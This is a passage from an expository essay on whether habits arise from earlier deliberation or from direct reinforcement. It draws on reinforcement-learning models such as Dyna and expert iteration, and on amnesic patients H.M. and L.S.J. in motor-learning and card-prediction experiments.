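# Habits learned without deliberation: amnesic patients, animals trained by reward, and model-free reinforcement learning

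## The claim that habits come from earlier deliberation, and what would count against it

A habit is an action that comes readily in a familiar situation, with little or no thought about its consequences. Such actions make up much of daily life. In *A New Look at Habits and the Habit–Goal Interface*, Wood and Neal (2007) cite diary studies in which people recorded once an hour what they were doing. About 45% of the entries were things the person tended to do in the same place almost every day.

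Researchers who study how habits arise borrow much of their vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which a program improves its behaviour from numerical rewards. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each situation. A learner can compute its policy afresh on each occasion, or it can use a stored, or *cached*, policy to act at once without working out the consequences. *Deliberation* is the slow process of choosing by working out what the possible actions would lead to. A chess player who looks five moves ahead deliberates, and so does a chess program that searches through possible continuations.

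On one influential view, habits come from earlier deliberation. A slow process works out what to do, a fast process learns to copy the answer, and the habit remains after the deliberation stops. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of copying *distillation*. The view explains why beginners think hard and experts don't, and why most habits are fairly sensible. The rival account is *direct reinforcement*, in which rewards change the policy without anything ever computing the right action. People with amnesia who improve at tasks they cannot remember, animals that learn for food after brain lesions, and AI systems that learn from reward alone all seem to support direct reinforcement. Whether they do depends on which version of the deliberation view is being tested, because its defenders have made different claims.

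### Where the claim appears

The mechanism is easiest to see in Dyna, a family of learning programs from 1990. In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton tested one such program on a maze laid out on a 6-by-9 grid, with a reward only at the goal. The program starts with no information about the maze. As it moves, it adjusts a stored estimate of how good each location is and a stored tendency to go up, down, left or right from there. These tendencies are its cached policy. It also learns a model of the maze, which records where each move leads. Between real moves, it uses the model to simulate others, and it learns from both kinds by the same formula. Planning here is a form of rehearsal that changes the cached policy. A companion overview, *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*, describes this as "compiling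 planning results".

With 100 imagined moves for every real one, the program generally found and followed the best path by its fourth trip. Sutton also ran the program with no imagined moves. Halfway through the second trip, this version had learned only the last step before the goal, while the planning version had a policy covering much of the maze. Given enough trips, the version without planning learned too, and its paths became much shorter. So Dyna shows that a planner can train a cached policy and greatly speed up learning, but it doesn't support the idea that a cached policy needs a planner.

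Expert iteration has a more literal teacher. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) applied it to the board game Hex. The expert is a search program that plays out 10,000 simulated games before each move, and the apprentice is a neural network that picks a move with no lookahead. The network trains on the expert's choices, then guides the expert's next searches, which improves the expert for the next round of training. In a preliminary test without this loop, a network that had only imitated the search won 87 of 162 games against it. Several of the strongest board-game programs use versions of the same method. *Biasing MCTS with Features for General Games* (2019) defines the expert as the component that involves more "deliberation", meaning search or planning. Yet Anthony and colleagues offer expert iteration as an alternative to standard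 methods, which they point out train a network with no such teacher.

Psychologists reached a similar view much earlier by watching people learn skills. Paul Fitts, in 1964 and then with Michael Posner in 1967, divided skill learning into a cognitive, an associative and an autonomous stage. According to a textbook page from the publisher Human Kinetics, learners in the cognitive stage try to figure out what to do, attend to each step and often talk themselves through it, which is why some call it the verbal stage. John Anderson's theory ACT-R describes a mechanism for the transition. A learner starts by adapting a remembered or printed example to the new problem by analogy. With repetition, a general rule forms and the learner stops consulting the example. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997) call this the main route by which knowledge passes from declarative form (facts one can recall)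 to procedural form (rules for acting). Their claim is about knowledge that starts out declarative, and it doesn't settle whether some skills never pass through that form.

Wood and Neal give a version of this claim in the psychology of everyday habits: "Habits typically are the residue of past goal pursuit". In their example, a person first buys a newspaper with the morning coffee because they want the news or something to pass the time, and later the sight of the barista is enough to prompt the purchase. The word "typically" allows exceptions, and pursuing a goal doesn't require deliberating about how to reach it. A hungry rat that presses a lever is after food whether or not it has worked anything out. Wood and Neal also allow that the pairings of context and response behind a habit can arise unintentionally. Neal, Wood and colleagues (2012) report that most researchers trace habits to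 goal pursuit. They explain this by noting that people tend to repeat actions that bring rewards, but a believer in direct reinforcement would say the same. *Implementation Intention and Reminder Effects on Behavior Change*, a paper on a mobile health system, comes closer to the deliberation claim. In that paper, habit formation "typically depends on" a long period of consciously controlled exploration and practice, though "typically" again allows exceptions.

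Only one of these works drops the hedge. Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues (2016), in *Active inference and learning*, start from the theory that an agent acts so as to bring about the outcomes it prefers and to reduce its uncertainty about the world. Their simulated animal forages in a three-armed maze by evaluating possible sequences of moves. Meanwhile it keeps count of its own transitions from place to place, and it treats "I am acting out of habit" as one more hypothesis about its own behaviour. As the counts build up, that hypothesis wins, and the habit takes over. When Friston and colleagues changed what the animal preferred after 16 trials, it switched its behaviour immediately. When they waited until trial 48, the habit carried on regardless. They conclude that, if one accepts the theory, "there can be no model-free scheme that is learned autonomously". (*Model-free* learning means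 learning values or action tendencies from experienced rewards without using a model of what actions lead to.)

That conclusion is much stronger than the simulation supports. The simulated animal was built with a planner, so its habits could hardly have formed without one. Friston and colleagues also concede that their theory probably makes no new predictions about behaviour, because any behaviour is optimal under some set of preferences. If so, no record of an animal's choices could refute the theory as a whole. But a learner that forms habits when its planner is missing, or has nothing to work with, could count against the claim about autonomous learning.

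Other models that contain both a planner and a habit system connect them differently. In *Habits of Mind*, Éltető and Dayan (2023) train a habit module on action sequences that a planner has produced. The module learns through repetition, regardless of whether the plans were any good. In *Habits and Goals in Synergy*, by Han, Li and colleagues (2023), a simulated robot first learns habits from reward, then uses what it learned to plan its way to goals. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) propose that fast networks learn to predict the results of slow inference and so skip its computationally demanding intermediate steps. They present this as a promising idea about human minds rather than an established fact. Because models can be built with either planning or habits coming first, experiments are needed to determine the order in a given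 learner.

### Three strengths of the claim

Since the wordings differ so much, it helps to separate three versions and give each a name.

The *universal claim* is that every cached policy is a distillation of earlier deliberation, so one clear counterexample refutes it. Sutton's maze program, run without planning, already refutes it as a claim about all possible learners, but it is still interesting as a claim about brains. A weaker claim is interesting for machines too. It holds that reward alone can build only simple policies, and that anything complicated needs a teacher.

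The *majority claim* is that most cached policies come from deliberation. A few patients or rats cannot refute it. Testing it directly would require a census of habits, which nobody has taken, and it is unclear how to count them, since driving to work could be one habit or many. The best available evidence against the claim would be indirect. If learners without deliberation to train their habits still acquired the ordinary range of habits at roughly the ordinary speed, that would suggest deliberation is optional.

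The still narrower *healthy-adult claim* is that most *complex* cached policies in healthy adults, such as driving or touch-typing, began as deliberate performance. Stage theories of skill support this claim, which is the only one they were really about. Findings from brain damage are only indirect evidence, since they can show that another route exists without showing that healthy people take it. Refuting the claim would require showing that healthy adults learn complex skills just as well while something else occupies their capacity to deliberate, or while they hold a mistaken theory of the task. If amnesic patients learned simple responses but failed at complex ones, that would strengthen the claim.

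### Learning from reward and learning from a teacher

The two accounts of habit correspond to two different update rules. Let Q(a) be a learner's current estimate of what action a pays. The learner takes the action, receives a reward r, and adjusts:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − Q(a))

This update is called the *delta rule*, and its step size α lies between 0 and 1. Subramanian, Chitlangia and Baths (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology*, trace it to the Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning, in which an animal learns only when something surprises it. The term r − Q(a) is the surprise, or *reward prediction error*. In tasks with several steps, the error also includes any change in expected future reward, which is how the earlier moves in a maze get credit for reaching the goal. In a single-step task, that part is zero.

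The estimates still have to produce choices. A common way is the *softmax* formula, which gives the probability of choosing action a:

P(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(b))

The sum runs over all available actions b. When β is zero, the learner chooses at random, and when β is large, it nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate.

A learner with a teacher can do without estimates of reward. It holds a preference z(a) for each action, and its probability of choosing that action, π(a), comes from the same softmax formula with z in place of βQ. The teacher supplies a target p\*(a), which is 1 for the action it recommends and 0 for the rest. The target can also be graded: Anthony and colleagues used the share of simulated games that the search had spent on each move. They trained their network to reduce the loss −Σ p\*(a) log π(a), which is smallest when the learner's probabilities match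 the teacher's. For a plain table of preferences, stepping down the slope of that loss gives

z(a) ← z(a) + η(p\*(a) − π(a))

where η is again a step size.

| | Direct reinforcement | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Update | Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − Q(a)) | z(a) ← z(a) + η(p\*(a) − π(a)) |
| What changes | the estimate for the action taken | the preferences for all actions |
| Information the rule needs | which action the learner took, and the reward that followed | the teacher's choice in this situation |
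| Information the rule can do without | the right action, the payoff of the other actions, any model of the task | any reward, or even an attempt by the learner |

Suppose each learner chooses between two buttons. The right-hand button gives a point on most presses, and the left-hand one seldom does. The parameters are α = 0.5, β = 2 and η = 1. Every estimate and preference starts at zero, so each learner at first picks the right-hand button half the time.

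The reward learner happens to press left first and gets no points. Q(left) was already 0, so the error is zero and nothing changes. Next it presses right and gets a point, which raises Q(right) from 0 to 0.5 and the softmax probability of pressing right to 0.73. A second point raises Q(right) to 0.75 and the probability to 0.82.

The taught learner doesn't have to press any buttons. Suppose its teacher has worked out from the instructions that the right button is better. After one lesson, the learner's preferences are 0.5 for right and −0.5 for left, so its probability of choosing right is 0.73. After a second lesson, the probability is 0.82. These values match the other learner's to two decimal places, even though the taught learner has never seen a reward and the other learned without advice.

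The two learners behave differently only when something unusual happens, such as the right button giving no reward on the next press. The reward learner's estimate then drops to 0.375, and its probability of pressing right drops to 0.68. The taught learner's teacher knows that one unrewarded press means little and repeats the lesson, which raises that learner's probability of pressing right to 0.87. Even this difference isn't decisive, since a teacher that tracks the rewards might also waver after an unrewarded press.

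Dyna makes it even harder to separate habit learning from deliberation, because it applies the same delta rule to imagined actions. If its model predicts one point for pressing the right button, an imagined press raises Q(right) to 0.5, exactly as a real point would. Finding that a brain uses the delta rule would therefore not show whether a habit came from deliberation. We would also need to know whether the reward r came from the world or from a model.

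### What amnesia removes and what it leaves

The human cases in this debate are mostly people with damage to the *medial temporal lobe*, which consists of the hippocampus and the cortex around it. The most famous, known as H.M., lost much of this region in surgery for his seizures. *The neural basis of implicit learning and memory* (Reber, 2013) describes the result as a selective deficit. H.M. had great difficulty forming new lasting *declarative memories*, which are memories of facts and events that a person can consciously recall, but his other high-level abilities remained largely intact. Such damage generally spares language and attention. These patients can reason, hold a few things in working memory for as long as they keep attending to them, and remember most of what they knew long before the damage, though often not what they learned in the last few years before it.

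Amnesic patients can still deliberate, but they don't keep a lasting memory of it. A patient can work out a good answer during a trial, act on it, and forget the reasoning a few minutes later. That reasoning may have trained a habit in the meantime, so we can't conclude that these patients learn without deliberation.

The two-button task shows when this worry has force. An internal teacher needs information as well as intelligence. If the patient returns on the tenth day with no memory of any earlier press, reasoning cannot reveal which button is rewarded, because the two look alike. The best target an internal teacher could supply is a probability of one half for each button, and if the cached policy already favoured the right-hand button at 0.82, that target would push it back towards chance. When the patient still presses the right-hand button on most trials, starting with the first press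 of the day, something other than that morning's reasoning has carried the knowledge over. The worry does have force if a clever person could work out the answer from the task itself, because the internal teacher could then supply it on every trial.

Even when the correct answers are arbitrary, the patient could remember for a few seconds which button was rewarded and silently rehearse it. This would be a small-scale form of distillation, but the rehearsal would draw only on the action just taken and the reward that followed, which is exactly the information the delta rule uses. A defender of the deliberation claim could still count this as deliberation, but the word would then mean little more than noticing a reward.

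Reber also cautions that when a patient with medial temporal damage learns normally, the result shows only that the learning does not depend on the damaged region, not which part of the brain did the learning. Many researchers point to the *striatum*, the input region of a group of deep brain structures called the basal ganglia, where the chemical messenger dopamine adjusts the links between situations and actions. Evidence for the striatum's role has to come from sources other than the amnesia.

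### Two meanings of "habit"

Memory researchers define a habit by how it was learned, while researchers who study animal conditioning define it by what drives it now. In memory research, a habit is a response that someone learns slowly and without declarative memory. In conditioning research, it is an action that persists when its outcome has lost its value. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes such actions as ones performed without their goal "in mind", unlike actions that an animal performs because it remembers and values their outcomes. The standard test is outcome devaluation, in which an experimenter makes a reward unwanted and then tests whether the animal still performs the action when no reward is available.

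A behavior can count as a habit in conditioning research but not in memory research, or the reverse. Someone who drives to work when they meant to go to the shops, a slip that Wood and Neal mention, has a habit in the conditioning sense but may remember well how they learned the route. An amnesic patient might learn a response slowly, with no memory of the lessons, and still drop it as soon as its reward became worthless. A memory researcher would call that response a habit, while a conditioning researcher would call it a goal-directed action.

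Much of the confusion about the deliberation claim comes from switching between these meanings. *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* defends the view that a habit, once formed, runs without goals. This view concerns how habits operate and is compatible with any account of how they originate. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* treats it as beyond doubt that habits originate in learning that served the organism's goals, but finds little agreement beyond that. This claim also leaves open whether the learning involved deliberation.

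### Four tests for a counterexample

Anyone who offers an example of a habit learned without deliberation has to answer four questions: whether the learner stored a cached policy, whether a deliberative teacher was absent, whether the learning came from reward, and whether an intact learner would learn the same way.

A rat that runs straight to the food may be repeating a cached left turn, or it may be planning each run from a map of the maze. If it is planning, it has learned the maze but has no cached policy, so the case is not evidence about whether habits come from earlier deliberation. Speed and accuracy while the learner's attention is elsewhere are each some evidence of caching. Persistence after the reward is devalued is better evidence, but Bouton reports that a change of context or an unexpected reward can make behaviour goal-directed again, so a single devaluation result describes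 behaviour only in the setting tested.

The hardest thing to establish is that no deliberation helped train the habit, because deliberation can come from several sources. The learner may have used working memory or undamaged brain regions. An animal without a hippocampus, for example, may still plan with its frontal cortex. The deliberation can also be someone else's, as when an experimenter explains the task or guides the learner's hand. A machine may learn from the deliberation of others if its training data was written by people who had thought about the problem.

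Even when a habit forms without any deliberation, reward may not be the cause. The psychologist Edward Thorndike distinguished a law of effect, by which satisfying results strengthen a response, from a law of exercise, by which mere repetition does. If a habit grew by exercise and no planner had chosen the repeated acts, it would count against the claim that all habits come from earlier deliberation, but it would not support direct reinforcement. Some feedback also gives more information than a reward does. A learner who sees the correct answer after each mistake, or sees how far and in which direction a movement missed, receives a target, much as the apprentice network does. The cleanest check is to hold practice constant and vary only the reward.

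The last test determines how widely a case applies. Reber notes that healthy people usually acquire conscious and unconscious memory of a task at the same time, which makes it hard to tell which of the two guides them. Brain damage may reveal a way of learning that the intact brain has but seldom uses. If patients need hundreds of trials to learn something that healthy people learn in ten, the healthy group is probably learning it differently, and the patients' results don't count against the claim about healthy adults. The same doubt applies to machines. Subramanian and colleagues observe that deep reinforcement learning has difficulty learning from as little experience as people do, so a policy that a program learned through reward alone may be one that a person would reach by thinking.

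## Motor skills learned by patients H.M. and L.S.J.

The best-known evidence that people can learn without remembering comes from a drawing exercise. After H.M.'s operation, the psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to trace a star with a pencil while watching his hand in a mirror. The mirror makes the hand seem to move the wrong way, so beginners keep straying off the outline. Over three days of practice, H.M. became faster and more accurate, although each day he did not remember having done the task before.

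De Brigard, in *Know-How, Intellectualism, and Memory Systems*, gives the number of tracings as 39, while Atlantic OER's online textbook *Introduction to Memory* gives 30. The error counts in Psychology Wizard's *Scoville & Milner (1957)*, a teaching page, are best treated as approximate. H.M. made about 30 errors on his first attempt, 20 on his second and 10 by his seventh. On the second day he started with about 25 errors and dropped below 10 straight away, and on the third day he made fewer than five each time. If these figures are right, his first attempt on day two was nearly as bad as his first ever, and he mostly kept an ability to recover quickly overnight, whereas by day three he was good from the start.

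H.M. also retained the skill. Macmillan's *Implicit memory without explicit memory* summarises a later series of tests in which he did seven tracings a session on three successive days, then again after a week, 15 days and nearly a year. He improved from session to session.

### How H.M. compared with healthy people

In 1968 Milner's colleague Suzanne Corkin reported H.M.'s results on three more motor tasks, and De Brigard re-examines her data. In rotary pursuit, H.M. held a metal stylus against a target on a spinning disc. Healthy controls improved steadily and reached their best in the seventh session. H.M. improved too, but levelled off in the fourth session at about half their performance. In bimanual tracking, he followed two moving tracks at once, one with each hand. The controls were nearly perfect by the seventh session, but his progress was erratic and he never reached their level.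 In the third task, he tapped the sectors of a circle in a fixed sequence of four, as fast as possible. He was slower than the controls but improved about as much from one test to the next.

*Revisiting the Role of the Medial Temporal Lobe in Motor Learning* (McDougle, Wilterson and colleagues, 2022) argues that H.M. was markedly worse than matched controls on every motor task except simple tapping, although textbooks often describe his motor learning as normal. De Brigard counts mirror drawing as a second exception.

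Amnesia may not fully explain the gap. *Further Analysis of the Hippocampal Amnesic Syndrome* (Milner, Corkin and Teuber, 1968) reports that H.M. had slightly poor coordination and reduced feeling in his hands, possibly from before the operation. Many researchers have also blamed his epilepsy drugs for slowing him down. De Brigard doubts this, because H.M. was sometimes as quick as the controls and also did worse on measures other than speed. Corkin suggested that the irregular movements in the tracking tasks were hard to anticipate without declarative memory.

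Some other patients have done better. In 1994 Tranel, Damasio and colleagues reported that all 28 of their amnesic patients learned rotary pursuit normally. But 13 of them had damage to the basal forebrain rather than the medial temporal lobe, and according to De Brigard, only three had lost hippocampal tissue on both sides. Amnesic patients seem able to improve at motor tasks, but it is much less certain that they improve as healthy people do.

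### The robot arm and the question of instructions

In 1997 Reza Shadmehr tested H.M. on a different kind of task, and he published the results with Jason Brandt and Corkin the next year. *Towards a computational neuropsychology of action* (Krakauer and Shadmehr, 2007) describes the sessions. H.M. used the handle of a robotic arm to move a cursor to targets on a screen. After a few minutes the arm began to push his hand off course, and with practice he learned to push back in advance. The experimenters could tell because they sometimes switched the force off without warning, and his hand then veered the other way. Researchers call this veering an *after-effect*.

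When H.M. returned from lunch four hours later, he said he had never seen the machine. But he sat down, took hold of the handle without being asked and looked at the screen. When a target appeared, his movements showed strong after-effects of the morning's training. He could hardly have produced them by reasoning, since he didn't remember any force to push against.

Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, dispute the conclusion usually drawn from cases like this, that motor skill doesn't need knowledge of facts. They point out that each time H.M. did mirror drawing, someone told him what to do, and he could use that knowledge during the session even if he forgot it afterwards. They also cite a study in which Shumita Roy and Norman Park gave amnesic patients tools whose purpose nobody could guess. The patients got better at handling the tools from day to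 day, but only if someone explained each day what the tools were and how to use them. Stanley and Krakauer think a skill such as tennis combines knowing what to do with doing it ever more precisely. They call this precision *motor acuity* and think it is all that patients like H.M. acquire.

The robot sessions, described in a paper Krakauer co-wrote, are evidence against part of this objection. He and Shadmehr expected that H.M. would need regular reminders of the instructions. After hitting a few targets, H.M. needed none, and the next day he reached for the handle and moved the cursor to the centre to wait for the next target. He had evidently kept something about what the machine was for as well as how to move it. Milner and colleagues saw a smaller example when they trained H.M. to trace a hidden maze by touch, using a ballpoint pen as the stylus. Before trial 81, he said the pen was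 for writing, but before trial 91 he said it was for tracing the right route with the fewest mistakes.

Some of what H.M. knew about the tasks may have been weak declarative memory, since he could learn a few new facts, very slowly. De Brigard describes a test in which H.M. gave precise information about 12 people who had become famous after his operation.

Instructions alone can't explain why H.M. improved. If he heard the same instructions on the first day and the third, and made 30 errors on his first tracing but fewer than five on his last, the practice in between must have changed something. A more troubling objection to calling this learning without deliberation is that anyone who looks into the mirror can work out that the pencil has to go the opposite way from how it looks. H.M. could have done so afresh in every session, with or without instructions, and trained a cached policy by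 acting on the answer.

### Errors that show which way to correct

This worry is smaller for the robot task, but it is unclear whether H.M. learned that task through reward. He did receive a reward of sorts, because a target exploded on the screen when he got the cursor to it in time. The explosions reminded him of hunting birds as a boy, and he repeatedly told the experimenters about it, including the gun he used and the woods behind his house. Krakauer and Shadmehr suggest that the explosions made the task valuable to him, and that he may have reached for the handle the next day because he expected a reward.

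That would explain why he practised, but not how he learned which way to push. An explosion shows only that a reach succeeded, and its absence doesn't show how to correct a failed one. The motor system can get better information by comparing what it predicted a movement would look and feel like with what happened. The difference, called a *sensory prediction error*, has a direction as well as a size.

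A standard laboratory task shows what the direction is worth. Suppose an experimenter secretly rotates the cursor's path 45 degrees clockwise. Let x be the number of degrees by which the learner now compensates in the other direction, and let p be the compensation needed, which is 45. After each reach, the learner updates x:

x ← Ax + B(p − x)

B is the fraction of the error that the learner corrects, and A is the fraction of earlier learning that survives until the next reach. If A = 1 and B = 0.1, a first reach that misses by 45 degrees raises x from 0 to 4.5. The next reach misses by 40.5 degrees, so x rises to 8.55. Each miss moves the learner closer to the correct angle. Someone who heard only "miss" after each reach would have to try different angles at random until one worked.

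Like distillation, this rule gives the learner a target, but nobody has to work the target out, because the learner can see where the cursor went. Learning can therefore happen without a deliberative teacher and still not be direct reinforcement. Much of what amnesic patients learn in motor experiments seems to be of this kind.

An experiment with healthy people separates the possible causes of this learning. Mazzoni and Krakauer (2006) told volunteers that the cursor would go 45 degrees counterclockwise of their hand, and that they could counter this by aiming 45 degrees clockwise of the target. The strategy worked at once, and errors fell almost to zero. But as the volunteers continued, the cursor drifted further and further from the target. They were frustrated at getting worse and didn't realise that they were adapting. The cursor had been landing on the target but not where they aimed,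 so the sensory prediction error remained and their motor system kept correcting it. This learning worked against both a correct strategy and the reward of hitting the target, so neither can have driven it.

Krakauer and Shadmehr report that patients with damage to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, are often severely impaired at learning to counteract the robot's forces, while damage to the basal ganglia seems to spare this ability. This also suggests that learning the corrections does not depend on dopamine in the striatum, which is part of the basal ganglia.

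Mirror drawing fits this account less well, because a mirror turns the usual correction into a mistake. Suppose a target is 20 degrees to the right of the line about which the display is mirrored. A reach straight at it sends the cursor 20 degrees to the left of the line, an error of 40 degrees. The natural response is to aim further right, but aiming 4 degrees further right moves the cursor 4 degrees further left and increases the error to 44 degrees. McDougle and colleagues cite evidence that automatic corrections do work against people in mirror tasks, and that people seem to need a deliberate strategy to overcome the reversal, at least early in training. H.M.'s mirror drawing, his most famous achievement, is therefore weaker evidence against the deliberation view than his performance with the robot arm.

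H.M. did worst where feedback gave him the least guidance. In one test, he had to find a hidden route across a board of metal bolts, with a click after every wrong step. Controls learned it in fewer than 25 trials. H.M. made 2,877 errors in 215 trials and showed no improvement. Milner and colleagues then shortened the route until he could hold all of it in mind. He needed 155 trials to complete three perfect runs in a row, but then retained much of what he had learned over gaps of up to six days. When they gave him a slightly longer maze that contained the same path, his practice didn't help him at all.

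A click distinguishes right steps from wrong ones much as a reward would, so the short maze is closer to learning from reward than the other motor tasks are. But the click also narrows down the remaining options, and the maze requires memory for the order of the turns, so it is not a pure test of learning from reward. If H.M. did learn the route from reward-like feedback, he learned it extremely slowly.

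### Four tasks for L.S.J.

McDougle and colleagues tried to separate these kinds of learning in a single patient, L.S.J. In 2007, viral encephalitis destroyed nearly all of her hippocampus on both sides and damaged other areas, including part of the left frontal lobe. Her reasoning, working memory and vocabulary remained good, however, and she could still play the violin. She was 65 when she did three reaching tasks with a robotic arm and 67 when she did a fourth task with a keyboard. Ten controls of similar age and education did the reaching tasks in the same order. Another 30 did the keyboard task online, but the researchers excluded two of them.

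At first, L.S.J. kept forgetting that she had to move one coloured circle onto another. She had been a keen amateur pilot, so the researchers turned the circles into an aeroplane and a runway, and she no longer forgot. This partly supports Stanley and Krakauer, since she could hardly practise without knowing the goal. It also shows that what she already knew about flying could supply that goal.

The *mirror-reversal* task took three days and included 900 mirrored reaches. L.S.J.'s error fell by 23 degrees and the controls' by 27, a difference well within the normal range. Her progress was less stable, however. Her performance collapsed late on the first day, and she lost more of her improvement than the controls did between the second and third days. When the mirroring stopped, the controls soon reached normally again, but L.S.J. kept making reversed movements.

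In the *rotation* task, the plane landed 45 degrees clockwise of where the hand had gone. After 80 reaches, L.S.J. was compensating by about 26 degrees and the controls by 24. Her remaining error of 19 degrees put the plane about 3 centimetres from the middle of the runway. That was probably too far for a hit, so hits are unlikely to have taught her much of the compensation. The researchers then removed the rotation for 80 reaches. The controls returned to normal, while L.S.J. changed only slightly. When the rotation came back, the controls relearned it faster than the first time, and L.S.J. showed much less of this benefit. McDougle and colleagues think she couldn't retrieve the strategy that had worked before, but they acknowledge that the result is hard to interpret because she had never fully unlearned the rotation.

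Several weeks later, L.S.J. repeated the rotation task, but this time she saw where the plane had landed only after a one-second delay. Earlier studies had found that a short delay weakens or abolishes automatic correction but leaves deliberate strategies intact. With the delay, L.S.J. showed only brief and scattered signs of compensating for the rotation. She could easily have remembered her aim for one second, so if she had used a deliberate strategy in the original task, it should have survived the delay. Her original learning was therefore probably due mostly to automatic correction. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one patient in one session and no controls did the delayed version. Delays can also impair amnesic patients' learning when the feedback is a reward, so sensitivity to delay doesn't by itself show that L.S.J. learned from sensory errors.

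L.S.J. did best in the force-field task, which resembled the one H.M. had done. On a scale where 1 means perfect compensation for the force, she reached 0.90 and the controls averaged 0.79. McDougle and colleagues fitted a model in which a fast and a slow process respond to the same error, each with its own values of A and B in the rule above. The controls' fast process kept on average only 25% of its learning from one reach to the next, which let them adapt quickly when the force reversed. L.S.J.'s kept 87%. A high value makes the process rigid in this model, and participants with higher values tended to unlearn more slowly. The comparison needs some caution because the force depended on speed and L.S.J. tended to move more slowly than the controls.

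In the *keyboard* task, L.S.J. had to fly a helicopter across a 5-by-5 grid to a landing pad within six seconds. The start and finish never changed, and the best route always took six key presses. A perfect run earned 100 points, and each extra press lost five. When the keys moved the helicopter in the expected directions, such as the right-hand key moving it right, she improved about as much as the controls. Then the researchers assigned the keys arbitrarily, so that one might move the helicopter diagonally down and to the left. With three such keys, she succeeded once in 33 trials and gave up. With six, she completed the session but never succeeded, while the controls learned.

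This result supports the deliberation view most. The controls could find out what each key did, remember it and plan a route. L.S.J. couldn't retain what the keys did, so she had little to plan with, and she didn't form a habit instead. McDougle and colleagues argue that the keyboard task comes closer to requiring a new skill than the other tasks do, because adapting to a rotation or a force only restores an old skill, reaching, under unusual conditions.

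L.S.J.'s results don't show that she couldn't learn from reward, because she earned points only when the helicopter landed, and it almost never did. With so few rewards, a delta-rule learner would have learned almost nothing either. Each arbitrary mapping also lasted at most 70 trials, fewer than half as many as H.M. needed for his shortened maze.

### Learning a sequence of key presses

Researchers have also tested whether amnesic patients can learn the order of a series of movements. In the *serial reaction time task*, a target appears in one of four places on a screen, and the participant presses the matching key as fast as possible. The order of the places repeats, but participants aren't told this. People get faster, and they slow down again if the order changes, often without noticing that there was a pattern. Mary Jo Nissen and Peter Bullemer reported in 1987 that amnesic patients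 also learned such sequences.

In the early sequences, a participant could often predict the next place from the current one alone, as Miller, Kennard and colleagues (2024) explain in their review of this research in *Differential effects of bilateral hippocampal CA3 damage on the implicit learning*. In a *second-order* sequence, the learner has to combine the last two places. For example, place 3 might lead to place 1 if the target came from place 2, but to place 4 if it came from place 1.

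Results with these harder sequences are mixed. Tim Curran found that amnesic patients learned them less well than controls. Muriel Vandenberghe and colleagues found that patients became sensitive to a second-order sequence that never varied, but not to one with some randomness. The patients couldn't reproduce the sequence when asked.

Miller and colleagues studied nine men with damage on both sides to CA3, a small part of the hippocampus. The men watched a repeating second-order series of Japanese characters while counting the ones in bold type, and five minutes later they judged whether short extracts were old or new. They could recognise the series if the characters had appeared in four different places, but did no better than chance if all the characters had appeared in one place. Damage to CA3 therefore doesn't abolish the learning of complicated sequences. But the men pressed no keys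 during training, so they learned a pattern of events and may not have learned a policy for acting. It is also possible that the rest of their hippocampus did the learning.

Even when participants press keys, these experiments provide little evidence about direct reinforcement, because the target shows the correct key on every trial and the reward doesn't depend on whether the participant has learned the order. Participants seem to learn by predicting what comes next or by repeating the movements. Deliberation probably contributes little either, at least when they don't notice a pattern, since they have no reason to look for one.

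### Applying the four tests

The errors H.M. and L.S.J. made after conditions changed are the clearest evidence that their learning was cached. H.M. pushed against a force that was no longer there, and L.S.J. kept reversing her reaches after the mirror was gone. Neither behaviour would make sense if they were calculating afresh what would work. L.S.J.'s perseveration may partly reflect a failure to notice that the situation had changed, and McDougle and colleagues suggest that the medial temporal lobe helps link stored movements to the right context. Even then, she would have been using a stored policy, but in the wrong circumstances.

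The evidence that deliberation did not train the skill is good for force fields, fairly good for rotation and poor for mirror drawing. It casts doubt on the universal claim, because H.M.'s movements adapted in ways he had not worked out and could not remember. A defender can reply that H.M. already knew how to reach, and that adjusting an old policy is different from acquiring one. But a defender who says this accepts that experience can change a cached policy without deliberation, and is left claiming only that deliberation must have created the policy. These experiments don't show where H.M.'s ability to reach came from.

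The motor tasks do not provide evidence for direct reinforcement, because none of the experimenters held practice constant and varied only the reward. In most of the tasks, the patients could also see which way they had gone wrong.

Healthy people learn partly the same way as these patients. Mazzoni and Krakauer's healthy volunteers adapted automatically even when this made their performance worse, so automatic correction isn't just a fallback that appears after brain damage. But healthy people also form strategies, drop them when conditions change and remember them later, and the patients were consistently worse at this. The keyboard task depended almost entirely on these abilities, which somewhat supports the claim that healthy adults start learning complex skills by deliberating.

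## Amnesic patients predicting the weather from cards

H.M. could have worked out the right movement in mirror drawing afresh each day. In the early 1990s, Barbara Knowlton, Larry Squire and Mark Gluck gave amnesic patients a game that nobody could solve this way. The player pretends to be a weather forecaster and must learn which cards go with sun and which with rain. The cards show only geometric shapes, so the player can't deduce from the instructions that squares mean sun.

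### How the game works

*Dissociations Within Nondeclarative Memory in Huntington's Disease* (Knowlton, Swerdlow and colleagues, 1996) describes the original version of this *weather prediction task*. A computer shows one, two or three cards from a set of four, marked with squares, diamonds, circles and triangles. The player has five seconds to press a "sun" key or a "rain" key. A right guess brings a high tone, a smiling face and one more point on a score bar. A wrong guess brings a low tone, a frown and the loss of a point. Either way, a picture of the actual weather then appears above the cards for two seconds.

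The cards predict the weather only loosely. The computer randomly assigns the shapes to their roles for each player. For one player, sun might come on 75% of the trials with squares, 56% of those with diamonds, 44% of those with circles and 25% of those with triangles. The cards can appear in 14 combinations, each with its own odds of sun. For this player, sun comes 92% of the time when squares and diamonds appear together, and half the time when squares and triangles do.

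The researchers count an answer as correct if it names the likelier weather for that combination, even if the weather turned out differently and the player saw a frown. They leave out the two combinations with even odds. Someone who guesses throughout will score about 50%, and someone who always picks the likelier weather will score 100%, despite seeing a frown on roughly a quarter of trials.

Remembering that squares once came with rain therefore helps little and may even mislead. Knowlton and her colleagues expected players to rely more on a tally built up over many trials than on memory of any single one.

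### Learning the cards by the delta rule

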